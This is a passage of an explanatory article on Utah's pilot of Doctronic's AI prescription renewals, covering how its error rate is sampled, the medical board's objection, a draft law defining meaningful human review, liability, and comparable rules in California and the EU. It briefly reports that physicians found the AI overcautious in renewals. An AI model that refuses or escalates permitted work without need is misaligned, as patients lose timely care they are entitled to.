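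The results also show how well the AI identifies cases that need a physician. Of every 1,000 cases, it referred 193 that physicians agreed needed referral. It recommended renewal in another 22 where neither physician accepted the recommendation, so it caught about 90% of the cases that needed more attention (193/215). Counting every case in which the first physician had doubts, it caught 75% (193/258). In phase 3, the 22 renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, and a later review of a 10% sample would find about two of them.

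Most of the 22 were probably not dangerous. In an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at worst, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they did with each other.

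But the physicians and the AI could agree and both be wrong. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys had begun to fail and the AI didn't find out, the AI and the physician would both approve the drug. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which would be most useful if it compared the AI's decisions with patients' full medical records.

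The company can also change the system after building its record. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found the AI overcautious. That might help patients, but the 250 reviewed prescriptions would then have come from a more cautious AI than the one working unsupervised. A fair rule would restart at least part of the count after any change that affects which cases the AI approves.

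### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

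The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials reasoned that the pilot was already operating safely because physicians were reviewing every refill. That answered the board's worry about April, but not its worry about the later phases, which remove that review.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a better reply in May. It points out that in ordinary primary care, clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. The board was comparing the AI with careful reassessment, which many patients don't get. The memo concedes that nobody has precise data on how carefully clinicians review refills, and that missing laboratory results and blood pressure readings matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients mostly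 have.

The memo proposed more review where the risk is higher. For example, a patient on the blood thinner apixaban would answer questions about bleeding at each refill, and a physician would get involved if any answer was worrying. She would also need a physician visit after about 90 days and current lab results on file. The office recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and has removed it. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

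Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, and then check on other health problems. These visits can help patients even when the physician renews the prescription carelessly. AI renewal would remove this reason to come in, but the agreement limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, which should preserve some of the visits.

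### Slow progress toward less review

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, for prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they could eventually provide care without human review. Nolla's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's pilot because its AI can diagnose acne and issue a first prescription, though only for low-risk creams and gels. A severe adverse event would return Nolla's pilot to full physician review.

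Doctronic has moved slowly. In July the Associated Press reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. But *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that on November 4 the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request. From January through September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to data Doctronic reported to the state, cited by Nonalgorithmic. Many of the others presumably ended before the AI could make a recommendation, for example because the drug wasn't on the list.

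If the medication groups match the nine categories in the agreement, they would need 2,250 prescriptions in total to leave phase 1. At the pace of the first nine months, reaching that total would take almost three years from the launch, although groups with popular drugs would finish phase 1 much sooner.

Full review may be hard to sustain for that long. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, the $4 fee covers about a minute and a half of review, before Doctronic's other costs. The company therefore has a strong reason to leave phase 1, and its physicians have a reason to review quickly until it does.

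### Utah's definition of meaningful review

On November 24, 2026, Utah's AI office posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session that tries to define what a reviewer must do. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes it in detail. A review is meaningful only when a licensed clinician judges each patient's own output before the patient receives it, and is free to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that don't count:

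- reading some of the outputs and not the rest
- reading an output once the patient already has it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in, and nothing more
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- giving a clinician so much to review, or so little time or information, that she can't judge each case

Most physician supervision of nurse practitioners would fail this test. Chart review usually covers a sample and takes place after the visit, and a physician available only by phone evaluates nothing unless someone calls. Cigna's batches of denials would also fail, because the doctors who signed them had too little time and information.

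The draft sorts AI into systems that leave the decision to a clinician, systems that act first under an approved protocol and get reviewed afterward, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Only the first kind could operate freely. The others would need a sandbox agreement, which is temporary and subject to audits, so the draft doesn't ban sampling or later review. Doctronic already has such an agreement, but Utah's sandbox agreements last at most three years, including extensions. After that, the company would have to return to reviewing every prescription renewal unless the legislature changed the law again.

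This fits the sampling mathematics. A sample of 1,250 can show that a system's error rate is low, which is a good reason to let the system do more, but it doesn't protect patients whose cases nobody reviewed. The draft keeps a company from presenting a low error rate as protection for those patients.

The ban on overloaded reviewers is the most valuable item on the list and will be the hardest to enforce, because the summary gives no number of outputs or minutes. A physician who approves 300 renewals a day could say they were easy. The limit in the smear rules is crude, but an inspector can check it by counting slides. Utah could require hospitals to log how long reviewers have each case open, and set caps for particular tasks once it had the data. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants medical boards to require records of when clinicians override or reject an AI's output. Such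 records would help too, provided someone tests whether the reviewers notice errors.

### Who pays when review fails

The draft would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output had met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could rebut this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. This is fair to the clinician, but it gives her more protection when the system shows less of its evidence. The draft partly offsets this by leaving hospitals and developers exposed to liability, including for how they choose and monitor a system. For AI that acts before a clinician reviews its work, whoever controls the system could be sued for malpractice like a health care provider, and no sandbox agreement could waive that liability.

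Jurors may be more favorable to radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's result. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in Nature Health in which about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only once, after an AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Reading first makes the reviewer less likely to be swayed by the AI's answer, so this method is probably more accurate as well as legally safer. But it takes longer, and a hospital that bought the AI to save time may not allow it.

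### Laws elsewhere

Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July. Some state laws require human review in general terms. Nevada, for example, lets mental health providers use AI only for administrative work and requires independent review of any output, according to a summary from the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

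California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. It covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, notes that these tools must base their decisions on specified information. The law bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's history, circumstances and clinician's recommendation. Insurers can still let software approve claims without a human.

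Utah's pilot has the same asymmetry, since Doctronic's AI would eventually approve renewals alone but has to send doubtful cases to a physician. The arrangement suits insurance better than prescribing, because an insurer whose software wrongly approves a claim usually loses only money. If an AI wrongly renews a prescription, the patient may take a drug that harms her, and no physician will have reviewed the renewal.

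SB 1120 specifies what the reviewer must consider but sets no minimum time and no cap. A patient can argue that nobody could consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, as the patients suing Cigna have done under California law. A reviewer who took 30 seconds would be much harder to challenge.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require anyone to examine each output. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

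A hospital could therefore probably comply even if its staff read only some of the AI's output, as long as that was reasonable given the risk. This flexibility makes sense for a law that covers everything from hiring software to medical devices, but it leaves room for nominal supervision, as the Cicero Institute's bill does. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk AI to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, and a regulator could interpret that requirement to include enough time.

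Nobody yet knows how regulators will apply these duties. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
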